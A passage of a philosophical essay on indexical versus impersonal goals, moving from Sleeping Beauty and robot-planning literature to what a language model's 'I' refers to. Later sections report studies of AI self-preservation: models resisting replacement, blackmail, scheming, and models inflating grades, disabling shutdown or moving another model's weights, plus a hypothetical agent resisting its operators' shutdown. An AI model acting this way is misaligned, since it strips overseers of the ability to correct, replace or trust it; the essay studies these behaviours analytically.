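If Beauty is selfish, we have to decide whom she counts as herself. Armstrong calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one exists, and it is equally likely to be either. If it lands tails, both exist. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so she gets nothing from a world that contains only Snow White. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty also cares only about Sleeping Beauty when both exist, but if only one exists, she cares about that one, because the two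 are psychologically identical.

| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists (probability ¼) | Heads, only Snow White exists (¼) | Tails, both exist (½) | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her cause, or everyone's total wellbeing | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| The copies' average wellbeing | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

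The price Beauty will pay therefore doesn't show whether she is selfish. A physically selfish Beauty pays as much as one who would sacrifice herself for a cause, and a psychologically selfish Beauty pays as much as one who wants to raise the average for both copies. The price also varies among altruists, depending on whom they care about. By Armstrong's formula, a Beauty who averages over ten other people as well as the copies would pay up to about 65 pence instead of 50.

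We learn more from a choice in which one copy gives something up for another. Armstrong says it isn't obvious that Beauty would go without a chocolate on Monday so that she could have three on Tuesday. She should if she wants as much chocolate as possible for all her copies, but not if she cares only about the Beauty who is awake now. He also describes an intermediate case, in which she would rather have a chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but doesn't mind which of her own copies gets it. By Parfit's test, her copies have a common aim, but Beauty and Cinderella may not, even if Cinderella has the same attitude to her own copies.

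Armstrong's results for selfish agents are less secure than his result for the non-indexical Beauty. Selfish copies don't have the same preferences, so Beauty can't simply commit them on Sunday to a decision. Armstrong also needs the principle that agents should choose alike in two situations if both have the same possible combinations of choices and each agent gets the same from each combination. He admits that a causal decision theorist, who counts only what her own choice causes, could object to this principle, because it lets Beauty take into account that her copy will choose as she does, although neither choice causes the other.

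His theory generalizes this kind of link between choices. A *linking* is a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents can make, and it is *self-confirming* if both agents will make it true when they believe it. Two identical copies who believe they will choose alike do choose alike. If they believed they would choose differently, they would still choose alike, so that belief isn't self-confirming. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then makes the best choice given that linking. For the unnumbered repair machines, the linking is that both will take the power with the same probability, and the best probability is again one half. Armstrong adds that agents who are not identical may also have to negotiate over how to divide their gains.

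Other philosophers think we can learn something about Beauty's credences from her bets. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that Beauty can have trouble coordinating her choices across awakenings, but not if the payoffs are *additive*. He finds that in additive problems, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximizes her total expected payout, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. The coupon payoffs are additive because what one coupon pays doesn't depend on whether Beauty buys another, but the well payoffs aren't, because taking the power achieves nothing if the other copy takes it too.

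Conitzer's result supports thirders only if Beauty wants to maximize her total payout, and Armstrong points out that she might want something else. Both use expected payoffs. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead assumes that Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible, and concludes that her betting strategy is then the same whether she chooses it before the experiment or when she wakes.

### Carrying out a policy

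If an agent can choose a policy without a credence about who it is, perhaps it needs no self-locating beliefs. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) comes close to saying this. It says that because "You're all your copies at once," Beauty can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, but only until she learns which day it is.

In the coupon case, the best policy is to do the same thing on both days, so she can follow it without any belief about which day it is. Two repair machines that each take the power with probability one half don't need to know their numbers either. But a policy that repairs nine wells has different instructions for copy 1 and copy 2, so something has to make copy 1 follow the instruction for copy 1.

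McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, shows where this happens. In the revised theory, the program first calculates the expected value of every policy without using any input. When an input arrives, the program looks up the best policy's output for it. The two copies calculate the same best policy and act differently only because one receives "1" and the other "2".

We could deny that receiving "2" is a belief, at least if the builders put a permanent number in each copy. Nothing would then have to keep track of which copy each one was, as with François's legs.

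It is harder to deny when the copies have to find out their numbers. Suppose each reads its number from a worn label and gets it right with probability r, and one copy's mistakes are independent of the other's. They follow the policy "yield if you read 1, take if you read 2". They repair nine wells if both read correctly and six if both misread, because they then swap roles. If only one of them misreads, they repair nothing. The expected number of wells is:

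9r² + 6(1 − r)²

If r is 0.9, this comes to 7.35 wells. If r is one half, the label is no better than a coin toss, and the total falls back to 3.75. When r is 0.9, cleaning the labels so that the copies could always read them would add 1.65 wells. This gives each copy the same kind of reason to find out which one it is that the rescue robot had to look for a sign.

A copy's reading functions as a self-locating belief, like the changing entry in the rescue robot's inventory. Someone with a more demanding notion of belief may refuse to call the reading a belief, and neither decision theory requires us to call it one. But copies that have to do different things still need a state that differs between them, and it can differ while their goal stays the same.

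### Giving way to a successor

An agent with an impersonal goal can still care about what happens to itself, as a means to the goal. Suppose copy 1 wants only for wells to be repaired. It has the power now, and it will repair six wells if it keeps it. Its operators are thinking of shutting it down and giving the power to a successor. If copy 1 expects the successor to repair nine wells, it will accept the shutdown. If it expects the successor to repair only four, it will want to keep running.

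In the second case, copy 1 wants "that I keep the power", but only as a means, just as the rescue robot wanted to find out where it was. This want depends on copy 1's estimate that it would repair two more wells than the successor. If copy 1 instead thought the successor would either repair nine wells or break down and repair none, copy 1 would give up the power as long as the probability of nine was above two thirds, since 9 × 2/3 is 6, the number of wells copy 1 expects to repair itself.

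Armstrong's non-indexical Beauty has this kind of concern for herself. Her own life is secondary to her cause, but she has a good reason to stay alive if she is the best person to advance it. She has the same reason to protect anyone else who would advance it equally well. Similarly, copy 1 would give up its own power to defend copy 2 against a successor that could repair only seven wells.

Self-locating beliefs matter here too. Suppose only one copy is running, it can't read its number, and the successor would repair seven wells. It would give way if it knew it was copy 1, but not if it knew it was copy 2. If it thinks both are equally likely, it expects to repair 7.5 wells, so it will try to keep the power. If it then learns it is copy 1, it will stop resisting, although its goal hasn't changed.

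We can therefore learn little about an agent's goal from a single refusal to give way, and we should remember this when interpreting how language models behave when they face replacement. Copy 1 would refuse to give way to the successor that repairs four wells whether its goal was "wells are repaired", "wells are repaired by copy 1" or "wells are repaired by me". To distinguish the first goal from the other two, we could offer it a successor that it believes would repair nine. It should give way if it cares only about the wells. If it refuses, we should first check whether it overestimates its own abilities, because even a copy that cared only about the wells would refuse if it wrongly expected to repair twelve. To find out whether its goal favours copy 1 by name or favours "me", we would have to convince it that it was copy 2 and see which copy it then wanted to have the power.

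An impersonal goal also doesn't guarantee that an agent will let people replace it. The successor might be a better engineer than copy 1 but repair only four wells because its operators want most of the power for a hospital. Copy 1 cares only about wells, so it would have the same reason to resist this successor as an incompetent one. It might resist as hard as a selfish copy, and it could also enlist copy 2, which would want the same outcome.

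## Self-location and goals in the design of artificial agents

Someone who builds a robot has to decide what the robot will represent about itself. She can give it beliefs about where it is, or a goal that mentions it, or she can do neither and rely on the fact that its motors move only its own wheels. Since the builder knows what she put into the machine, artificial agents are useful for checking whether an agent must represent itself in its beliefs or its goals in order to act.

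### What a robot must know to pick something up

*Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (Lespérance and Levesque, 1990) presents a logic for a robot, ROB, that moves around a grid. ROB can go forward one square, turn left or right, sense whether there is an object on its square and what shape it has, and pick up an object or put one down. The logic is meant to specify what ROB must know to achieve a goal through these actions.

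They represent ROB's knowledge as the set of possibilities it has not ruled out. Each possibility consists of a world, an agent and a time, an idea they took from Perry and especially from Lewis's centred worlds. "Self" refers to the agent in the possibility, and "here" refers to self's position. ROB *can* achieve a goal by a simple action if it knows which action this is and knows that the goal will hold after it does the action itself.

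Suppose ROB is on square (3, 5) with nothing in its gripper, and there is a box on the same square. If ROB knows "there is a box here", the logic implies that it can get hold of something by picking up, even if it doesn't know which square it is on. If it knows only "there is a box at (3, 5)", this doesn't follow, because ROB may not know that it is at (3, 5). Knowing "there is a box where ROB is" isn't enough either, since it may not know that it is ROB. Robert Moore's earlier theory required the agent to know, of an individual who was in fact the agent, that this individual's action would work. Lespérance and Levesque argue that such knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient.

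They treat objects further away in the same way, using position relative to the robot:

RPOS(x) = (POS(x) − here) × ROT(−ORI)

POS(x) is the object's position on the grid and ORI is the direction the robot faces. ROT rotates the difference between the object's position and the robot's so that it is relative to that direction. If the box is at (3, 6) and ROB is at (3, 5) facing up the grid, the difference is (0, 1) and the relative position is (1, 0), or one square ahead. For a second robot at (2, 6) facing right, the box is also at (1, 0). Both robots can follow the plan "go forward, then pick up" without knowing where they are on the grid.

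ROB does need to know its grid position to use a map. If the map shows that the only object of a certain shape is at (7, 2), and ROB senses an object of that shape on its own square, it can infer that it is at (7, 2). A robot with the goal "the box is at (7, 2)" would have to do something like this before delivering the box. Lespérance and Levesque's *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995) starts from the same claim, that the knowledge an agent needs for action is generally indexical.

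Their subject is knowledge, but their logic can also sort goals. In most of their examples the goal is that self be holding something, which is indexical. The goals "the box is at (7, 2)" and "ROB is holding something" are both impersonal, although the second favours ROB. The definition of what a robot can do applies to all three goals. It requires the robot to know what will happen if *it* acts, but does not restrict what the robot wants to happen.

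### Machines without a symbol for themselves

Simpler machines work without a term like "self". *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman 1988) describes Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Pengi keeps track of "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which may be one bee now and a different one later, whereas a conventional program would give every bee a permanent symbol, such as BEE-34. Agre and Chapman call Pengi's approach a *deictic* representation, which picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing.

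The "I" in this label is there for human readers. Pengi's visual system picks out a bee and its circuits move the penguin in response. Pengi doesn't build the representation from separate symbols for itself, chasing and bees. If no ice cube is in line with the bee, Pengi can kick one cube so that it stops against another, then go round and kick the first cube at the bee. It never has to work out which penguin should kick, because it controls only one.

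Perry had described thought of this kind in *Thought without Representation* (1986). He imagines people in a place we call Z-land who have no contact with anywhere else and no name for where they live. When they see rain, they think "it is raining" and take their umbrellas. The thought is true only if it is raining in Z-land, so it *concerns* Z-land, although no part of it represents Z-land. An agent's beliefs can concern the agent in the same way. When Pengi registers that a bee is close, this is true only if the bee is close to Pengi's penguin.

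*Now*, a paper on indexicality in AI, says that nearly everyone in the field has built indexicality into the logical language that represents an agent's beliefs, as Lespérance and Levesque did. The paper proposes building it into the interaction between reasoning and acting instead.

If the Z-landers want it to rain, their wish concerns Z-land, just as their belief does. Suppose the people in the next valley also want it to rain, and there is only one cloud. The two groups then want different outcomes, although nobody has thought about herself or her valley. Two copies of Pengi would be in the same position if each were chasing a different bee and only one ice cube was available to them.

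So a goal can be agent-relative even if the agent has no symbol for itself. The Z-landers want rain in their own valley, and they can want this without having a word like "our", although we need such a word to say what they want. The absence of an "I" in a machine's code therefore doesn't show that its goal is impersonal. To find out, we have to ask what goal a second machine with the same code would have.

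### Why a flexible robot needs an "I"

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock ask what we would have to put into a robot to make it as capable as a human being. They argue that it would need a mental "I", a term that refers to the robot without describing it.

Their first example is a chess program whose goal is that black wins. The program represents only one board, and it has to distinguish the current position from later ones, but it never has to represent itself. Its goal is impersonal, so if two copies of the program played each other, the copy playing white would try to lose.

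A robot built for one familiar environment could use a description in place of "I", such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". Ismael and Pollock call this design "brittle". The robot would locate everything it saw relative to whatever fitted the description. If it discovered that nothing fitted, it would lose its reason to believe any of its earlier perceptual judgements. A robot that has to work in unpredictable surroundings needs a term for itself that doesn't depend on its properties.

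They give two main reasons why such a robot needs to think about itself in this way. First, people mostly have goals in which they play a special part, such as relieving their own hunger or writing the books they hope to write. A robot with goals like these needs "I" to formulate them. Second, a robot can't plan without judging what *it* can do. It learns this largely from the results of its past attempts, so it must be able to tell moving its arm from having its arm moved by something else.

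They illustrate the second reason with a robot spread around a room. Its cameras are in the corners of the ceiling, its computer is in a box between them, and its hands ride on electric carts on the floor. Its view of the room has no point that counts as "here", and when it sees a hand, nothing in the picture shows whether the hand is its own. It can find out by sensing its own movements and looking for a hand that moves in the same way. It can then learn that its "hunger" goes away when it backs its hands up to a wall socket and recharges them.

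If the robot's only goal in this example were that the plants in the room be watered, it would still have to find out which hands it controlled before it could water the plants. Ismael and Pollock find it hard to imagine an agent with no egocentric goals, but they say that even such an agent would need "I" to reason about what it could do.

Their argument shows that a robot's plans must use "I", but not that its final goals must. Their reason concerning goals is only that *if* a robot has personal goals, it needs "I" to formulate them. Their reason concerning planning applies whatever the robot wants, so it can't show that the robot wants something for itself.

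Ismael and Pollock make the stronger claim that even world peace is an egocentric goal, because each of them values "peace in my world among beings like me". "My world" doesn't make the goal agent-relative, since everyone who lives in this world would pick out the same one, but "beings like me" might. Two humans would probably have the same beings in mind, but a human and a robot might not, and they could then want different kinds of peace. However, Ismael and Pollock don't argue that everyone who wants peace wants it only for beings like themselves, and many people care about animals that are not much like them.

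They end by arguing that the robot's "I" may not refer to anything. The robot needs the symbol to connect its perceptions, goals and actions, and the symbol can do this whether or not it refers to anything. If they are right, indexical goals are more problematic than impersonal ones. The goal "that I be recharged" could still send the robot to the socket, but it is hard to see how it could ever be true, whereas "that the plants be watered" would be true whenever somebody watered them.

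### When a new belief changes an objective

A simpler design seems to count against keeping the first person out of goals. In *Modeling De Se Belief*, Molyneux and Teller describe an agent that keeps a file on each thing it thinks about, with separate parts for its beliefs and objectives. One file is headed "Designated Agent". When the agent decides that the Designated Agent should do something, it sends the instruction through an internal channel and obeys it. It sends instructions to anyone else over a public channel. Molyneux and Teller think this connection to action makes a belief de se. They don't think the belief leads to action because of some special first-person quality it already had.

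If the agent comes to believe two of its files are about the same thing, it links them, and everything in one then counts as in the other. Perry's shopper starts with a file for the messy shopper, which contains the belief "is making a mess" and the objective "patch the leaky sack". He sees in a mirror that a man in a loud shirt is making the mess, so he links his file for that man to the messy shopper file. Then he waves his arm, sees the man in the mirror wave, and links both files to his Designated Agent file. The instruction to patch the sack now goes through the internal channel, and he patches it.

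A single link has changed both his belief and his objective. He used to want somebody else to patch the sack, and now his objective is to patch it himself. Molyneux and Teller think the same is true of people, and that saying the change in belief caused the action is at best an oversimplification. If they are right, it seems wrong to say that Perry's shopper learned something about himself but still wanted the same thing.

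They are right that one of the shopper's objectives changed, but that objective was only a means to another. He wanted the messy shopper to patch the sack so that sugar would stop spilling on the floor. In their model, he could keep this further objective in a file for the floor. He never links that file to the Designated Agent file, because he doesn't think he is the floor, so the further objective doesn't change when he discovers that he is the messy shopper.

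We can test whether an objective was originally about the agent by again changing his belief about who he is, which in this model means breaking the link between two files. In another of their examples, Perry's job is to send out lottery prizes, and a Mr Perry has won. Suppose he wants the winner to get the money, comes to believe that he is the winner, and then finds out that it was a different Mr Perry. When he unlinks the winner's file from the Designated Agent file, "gets the money" stays in the winner's file, so he posts the prize to the other man. If the objective had started out in the Designated Agent file, it would stay there instead, and he would be sorry that the money went to someone else.

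Molyneux and Teller say that trying to make oneself rich is, on the face of it, selfish, while trying to enrich someone who merely happens to be oneself is altruistic. On their model, Perry would move from the altruistic aim to the selfish one when he linked the files. But if he only ever wanted the winner to be paid, finding out that he was the winner didn't make him selfish.

### Rewards from inputs, states and acts

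Designers often give an artificial agent a number to maximize. This number can be a function of the agent's own inputs, R(o), of the state of the world, R(s), or of both the state and the agent's act, R(s, a).

Imagine two robots that run the same program in a greenhouse with only enough water left for one tray. Tray 1, beside robot 1, holds four seedlings, and tray 2, beside robot 2, holds seven. Seedlings without water will die. Each robot has a moisture sensor in the tray beside it. An old pot blocks the hose to tray 2, so one of the robots would have to break the pot to water it.

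| What each robot maximizes | What robot 1 wants most | What robot 2 wants most |
|---|---|---|
| R(o): the reading on its own sensor | Water in tray 1 | Water in tray 2 |
| R(s): the number of living seedlings | Water in tray 2 | Water in tray 2 |
| R(s, a): living seedlings, minus 2 if it breaks the pot itself | Water in tray 2, after robot 2 breaks the pot | Water in tray 2, after robot 1 breaks the pot |

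The first objective is indexical, although the rule "maximize the reading" doesn't refer to either robot. Each robot applies the rule to the readings it receives, so its wiring determines which reading it tries to maximize, as the word "my" would in a sentence. If both robots received their readings from one shared sensor, the same rule would give them a common aim.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its inputs before it observes them. A reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to maximize the reward it receives through its inputs, would use the box to give itself the highest reward whatever was happening outside. Robot 1 could do much the same by moving its sensor into a puddle. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and concluded that under reasonable circumstances the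 reinforcement learner would then act exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive.

Agents can deceive themselves like this without having indexical goals, and the reverse is also possible. "Robot 1's sensor reads damp" is an impersonal goal. Robot 2 could have it too, and would then help to move robot 1's sensor into the puddle. Conversely, Ring and Orseau describe a knowledge-seeking agent that has no use for the delusion box, because false inputs would teach it nothing about its environment. Its goal is still indexical, because it wants to learn things *itself*. Two such agents with one telescope could each want to be the one looking through it.

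To address self-delusion, Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its inputs and actions, and then calculate value from that model. If robot 1 did this and valued living seedlings, it would have no reason to use the puddle, because it could predict that a damp sensor wouldn't keep any seedlings alive. This objective has the form R(s) and gives both robots the same first choice.

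Under the third objective, robot 1 gets 7 if robot 2 breaks the pot, 5 if it breaks the pot itself, and 4 if neither does and the water goes to tray 1. Robot 2 gets 7 if robot 1 breaks the pot and 5 if it does so itself. Each would rather break the pot than leave tray 2 dry, but would prefer the other to do it. The objective is agent-relative in the same way as a rule against killing even to prevent more killings, because each robot's payoff depends on whether it is the one that breaks the pot.

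An objective that depends on the agent's act, written R(s, a), is indexical only if its value would change if a different agent did the same thing with the same results. If both robots lost 2 points whoever broke the pot, the result would be worth 5 to each of them and they would have nothing to disagree about. Designers often include the act only to account for the resources it uses, such as electricity. They could include that resource use in their description of the world instead, and the agent would make the same choices.

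### Finding oneself in the model

Hibbard's agent learns its model from its own inputs, and it has to find itself in the model before it can predict the effects of its actions. In the greenhouse, a robot's model might contain two robots, and the robot would have to work out which one its commands moved. Like the shopper with the mirror, it could move an arm and see which robot's arm moved.

This doesn't make the robot's objective indexical, any more than the rescue robot's uncertainty about its station did. If robot 1 mistakes itself for robot 2, it may send the water to the wrong tray, but it will still score seven living seedlings as 7.

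An objective written as R(s) can still be indexical, because s doesn't always stand for a state of the whole world. In a simple maze problem, for example, the state may be the square the robot is on, and the robot gets a reward for reaching the exit. Its goal is then "that I reach the exit". In Lespérance and Levesque's terms, the value depends on the agent in the possibility as well as on the world.

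The robot's model may also leave out part of the world. Suppose each greenhouse robot models only its own half of the greenhouse and tries to maximize the number of living seedlings in its model. Robot 1 will try to get the water for tray 1, and robot 2 will try to get it for tray 2. If we then extended both models to cover the whole greenhouse, the robots would agree, even though they would still use the same rule to calculate value.

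The last difficulty is how to tell a robot what to value before it has a model. Hibbard says that the designer has to describe what the agent should look for, and the agent then has to match that description to something in the model it learns. Agre and Chapman had raised a similar problem for conventional planning programs. A goal such as "block A is on block B" is no use to a machine that can't tell which blocks are A and B, and identifying them is easy only if every object has a bar code.

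One way round the problem is to describe things by their relation to the robot, for instance as "the tray in front of me". Whether this makes the goal indexical depends on how the robot uses the phrase. The robot might use it once to find and label a tray, after which its goal concerns the tray with that label. Or it might apply the phrase again whenever it moves, as Pengi does with "the-bee-I-am-chasing". We could find out by moving robot 1 to the other end of the greenhouse. Its goal is indexical if it now tries to get water for tray 2, but concerns a particular tray if it still tries to get water for tray 1.

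Even if both robots use the phrase only once, they may still conflict. Robot 1 will label tray 1, robot 2 will label tray 2, and each will then want the water for the tray it labelled. Neither goal is indexical any more, but the two differ. If the designer wants the robots to share a goal, she will have to choose the tray herself, perhaps by painting a number on it that both can read.

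## What "I" refers to in a language model and whom its goals concern

The greenhouse robots shared a program, but each had its own sensor and stood beside its own tray, so we could ask which robot a goal concerned. That question is harder to ask about a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions. A company can use the same weights in many conversations at once, on computers in different cities. It usually also trains the model to write as a particular character, a helpful assistant.

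If the assistant writes "I want to keep running", "I" could refer to the weights, a computer, the conversation or the character. Any of these can end while the others continue.

### Candidates for "I"

David Chalmers argued in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that we are talking to *quasi-agents*, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks these quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not abstract models or pieces of hardware.

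Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the alternatives and Chalmers's reasons for rejecting them. Chalmers wants a candidate that actually does the processing, lasts through a conversation, and forms a single system with coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it seems to have. He rejects the *model*, the mathematical function that the weights define, because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the *physical instance*, a piece of hardware running the model, because one conversation may pass from a computer in New York to others in Texas and California, and a single computer may handle many conversations at once.

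A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Because companies sometimes switch to a different model partway through a conversation, Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch puts a new mind in the conversation. As a model processes text, it stores internal results and uses them to predict later words. For example, when researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and that this affected the words leading up to "rabbit". If another model took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would have the text so far but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit" instead.

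Beckmann and Butlin also use this example to answer Jonathan Birch, who thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. He concludes that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. They reply that the stored results provide a much richer connection, including states that work somewhat like beliefs and intentions.

Two further candidates for what "I" refers to involve a *persona*, a stable character with its own values and traits. One is a persona within a single virtual instance, and the other is a persona of a model across its conversations. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the usual assistant persona, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email. When the model took on an "evil" persona, the same pattern became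 strong for the fraudulent email. So a goal found in one persona may be missing from another that runs on the same weights.

There may be no single right answer to what a language model's "I" refers to. Beckmann and Butlin report Murray Shanahan's suggestion that it refers to different things in different contexts. They also mention Dung and Register's proposal that the answer should reflect models' concern for their own welfare, if they have any. On that proposal, we would need to find out what a model cares about before we could say what its "I" refers to.

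### What "keep me running" asks for

Suppose an assistant helping a museum archivist catalogue letters writes "keep me running". If "me" refers to a physical instance, the assistant is asking the company to leave a particular computer on, and continuing the conversation on another computer wouldn't satisfy the request. On the other readings, the choice of computer doesn't matter, but other changes do.

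The archivist might next close the conversation and start a new one with the same model. Or the company might retire the model everywhere, so that a newer one takes over the conversation. Or the company might keep the model but instruct it to write as a different character in every conversation, including this one.

| What "me" refers to | New conversation, same model | New model, same conversation | New character, same model and conversation |
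|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| The virtual instance | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| The thread | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| The model's persona, across conversations | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| The persona in this conversation | Ends | Ends | Ends |

What "me" refers to also affects who has a common aim. Suppose the same model is running in two conversations, and the company has enough computing power to continue only one. If "me" refers to the model, "keep me running" is the same goal in both conversations, and continuing either one satisfies it. If "me" refers to the virtual instance, the two goals conflict. So before we can apply Parfit's test to a language model's goal, we have to decide what counts as a second agent.

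The assistant might also want to keep running only so that somebody finishes the catalogue. Its final goal would then be impersonal, whatever "me" refers to.

### Whether models know what and where they are

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, together with its ability to act on that knowledge. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early large test of it. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the dataset contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Among other tasks, models have to report facts about themselves, recognize text they wrote and work out where they are deployed.

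A correct answer to such a question can be hard to interpret. A model may have learned the sentence "I am a language model made by a certain company" in training and repeat it as an actor repeats a line. It may also have learned a great deal about the model with its name without using any of it as information about itself, just as the other shoppers in Perry's example could know a lot about John Perry.

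*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) instead tests whether models can predict their own outputs, such as whether they would refuse a request or what they would associate with a word. A model seems less likely to have memorized these answers.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. The team judged situational awareness "weakly implausible", meaning that the evidence has serious flaws but on balance points against it. Their main worry about the studies that did find situational awareness was that self-knowledge is hard to tell apart from memorization. The verdict could have been "weakly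 plausible" with more generous scoring, and newer models may do better.

None of these tests can show whether a model's goals are indexical. An agent with either kind of goal may need to know where it is, as the rescue robot did. A model that failed every test could still have an agent-relative goal, as the people of Z-land do.

### Threats of replacement

Other researchers have told models that somebody plans to replace them and observed what the models did. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a well-known study of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes the behaviour as models with more autonomy turning to blackmail and espionage when threatened with replacement.

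We would expect a model with an indexical goal of staying in use to resist replacement. We would also expect this of a model with an impersonal goal if it believes its successor will do the work worse, as copy 1 believed in the wells example. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, prefers this instrumental explanation and denies that models have a survival instinct. This explanation is reasonable, but resistance alone doesn't favour it over an indexical goal.

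One useful test would be to tell the model that its successor has the same goal. If the model then stopped resisting replacement, this would be good evidence that it had not wanted to stay in use for its own sake. If it kept resisting, we would learn less, because it might care about itself, disbelieve us, or expect its successor to be less skilled.

Some evidence suggests that the resistance depends on the task. Elstner summarizes a study that tested agents in four realistic settings where *scheming*, or covertly working against the people they serve, could help them preserve themselves or gain resources. The agents almost never schemed, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency and the pursuit of goals could produce high rates of scheming, but text taken from the prompts of real products rarely did.

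Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports a similar finding from Google DeepMind. The model's scheming to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of its goal. The two accounts may describe the same research, so we shouldn't count them as separate confirmation.

A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake should resist shutdown whether or not anyone tells it that its task matters. These results are therefore evidence against the models having a strong goal of that kind, at least in the settings tested. They don't show that the goals behind the remaining resistance are impersonal, because a prompt such as "make sure you succeed" might give the model the goal that *it* succeed.

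Some measures of self-preservation can't distinguish the two kinds of goal. The scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives a single score from 1 to 10 for a model's attempts to protect its operation, abilities, values or goals. A high score could go to a model that cares only about the museum's letters, which might resist changes to its goal but hand over to a better model with the same goal. It could also go to a model that might let its values change as long as it kept running.

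Models may also have learned from their training text to defend themselves. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares the effects of training on different sets of answers. One set gave the model a first-person stake in continuing to run. Another removed that stake but still recommended keeping the model and mentioned the practical losses from stopping it. A separate model then questioned the trained models for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the transcripts for self-preserving reasoning or actions. The answers with the first-person stake produced the strongest self-preservation effect.

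This shows that first-person training text can make a model defend itself more, even in situations absent from its training, but not that the model acquired an indexical goal. The judge gave points for reasoning as well as actions, so a model could score higher partly by repeating the kind of reasons it had learned. In one transcript, the model, running a university help desk, argued that it should be kept through a change of systems. It scored 8 out of 10, but it cited its knowledge of past faults and the risks of the change, reasons that an agent with an impersonal goal could also give.

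### Changing which system the model is

We have often tested a goal by changing what an agent believes about who it is. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues did something close to this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), generating 1,000 scenarios in which someone must choose between an AI system already in use and a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score on a few standard tests was up to five percentage points higher. They gave each scenario to a model twice with the same scores, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the candidate.

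A model whose goal is that the better system be used, whichever that is, should give the same answer in both roles. If its goal is that *it* be used, it should recommend keeping the old system when it plays the old one and switching when it plays the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models reversed in this way in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.

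Caution about new software can't explain the reversals, because a cautious model would keep the old system in both roles. Models often cited the cost of switching as a reason to keep the old system, then dismissed that cost when they were the candidate to replace it.

But a model with an impersonal goal would also reverse if it overestimated whichever system it thought it was. This explanation has some support, since Migliarini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models grading texts favoured their own.

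The models may also have been playing the role they were given. When Migliarini and colleagues let OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reason for longer before answering, its rate of reversal fell from 69.8% to 37.9%. Longer reasoning seems more likely to weaken a hasty bias or a habit of playing along than a real desire to stay in use.

Longer reasoning may also help a model recognize that it is being tested. Migliarini and colleagues added "This is an evaluation" to the prompt for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B. The rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% for the version that reasons before answering and barely changed for the other. However, the reasoning version's original rate had varied by about 15 points between runs, so the fall may be partly due to chance.

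A low rate of reversal doesn't show that a model has an impersonal goal either. In a further test, Migliarini and colleagues gave models their real names and their published test scores. For nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in at least half of the trials. A model that wanted the better system in use would have rejected the lower-scoring challengers.

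This further test also bears on what "me" might include. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. In the original scenarios, describing the candidate as a "finetuned version" of the old system, meaning the same model after further training, reduced reversals by the non-reasoning Qwen from 76.6% to 67.9%. These models may count their descendants as themselves, or they may only expect a related model to fit in more easily, which would be a good reason to accept it even if they cared only about the work.

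### Protecting another model

In 2026, Potter and colleagues tested whether models would act to keep *another* model running. As Kahn describes the experiments, a model had to grade a second model or manage the files that held its weights, and doing this job honestly would get the second model shut down. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, but all seven models tested sometimes did, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown or moving the weights to another computer. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of working well with the other model.

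The goal "that I keep running" gives a model no reason to prevent another model's shutdown, unless "I" covers the other model too. The goal that the work be done well doesn't predict this behavior either, because the second model's work was poor by design. At least two other goals would predict it, namely the impersonal goal that no model be shut down and the goal "that *my* partners not be shut down", which is agent-relative in the same way as a father's goal that his own son survive.

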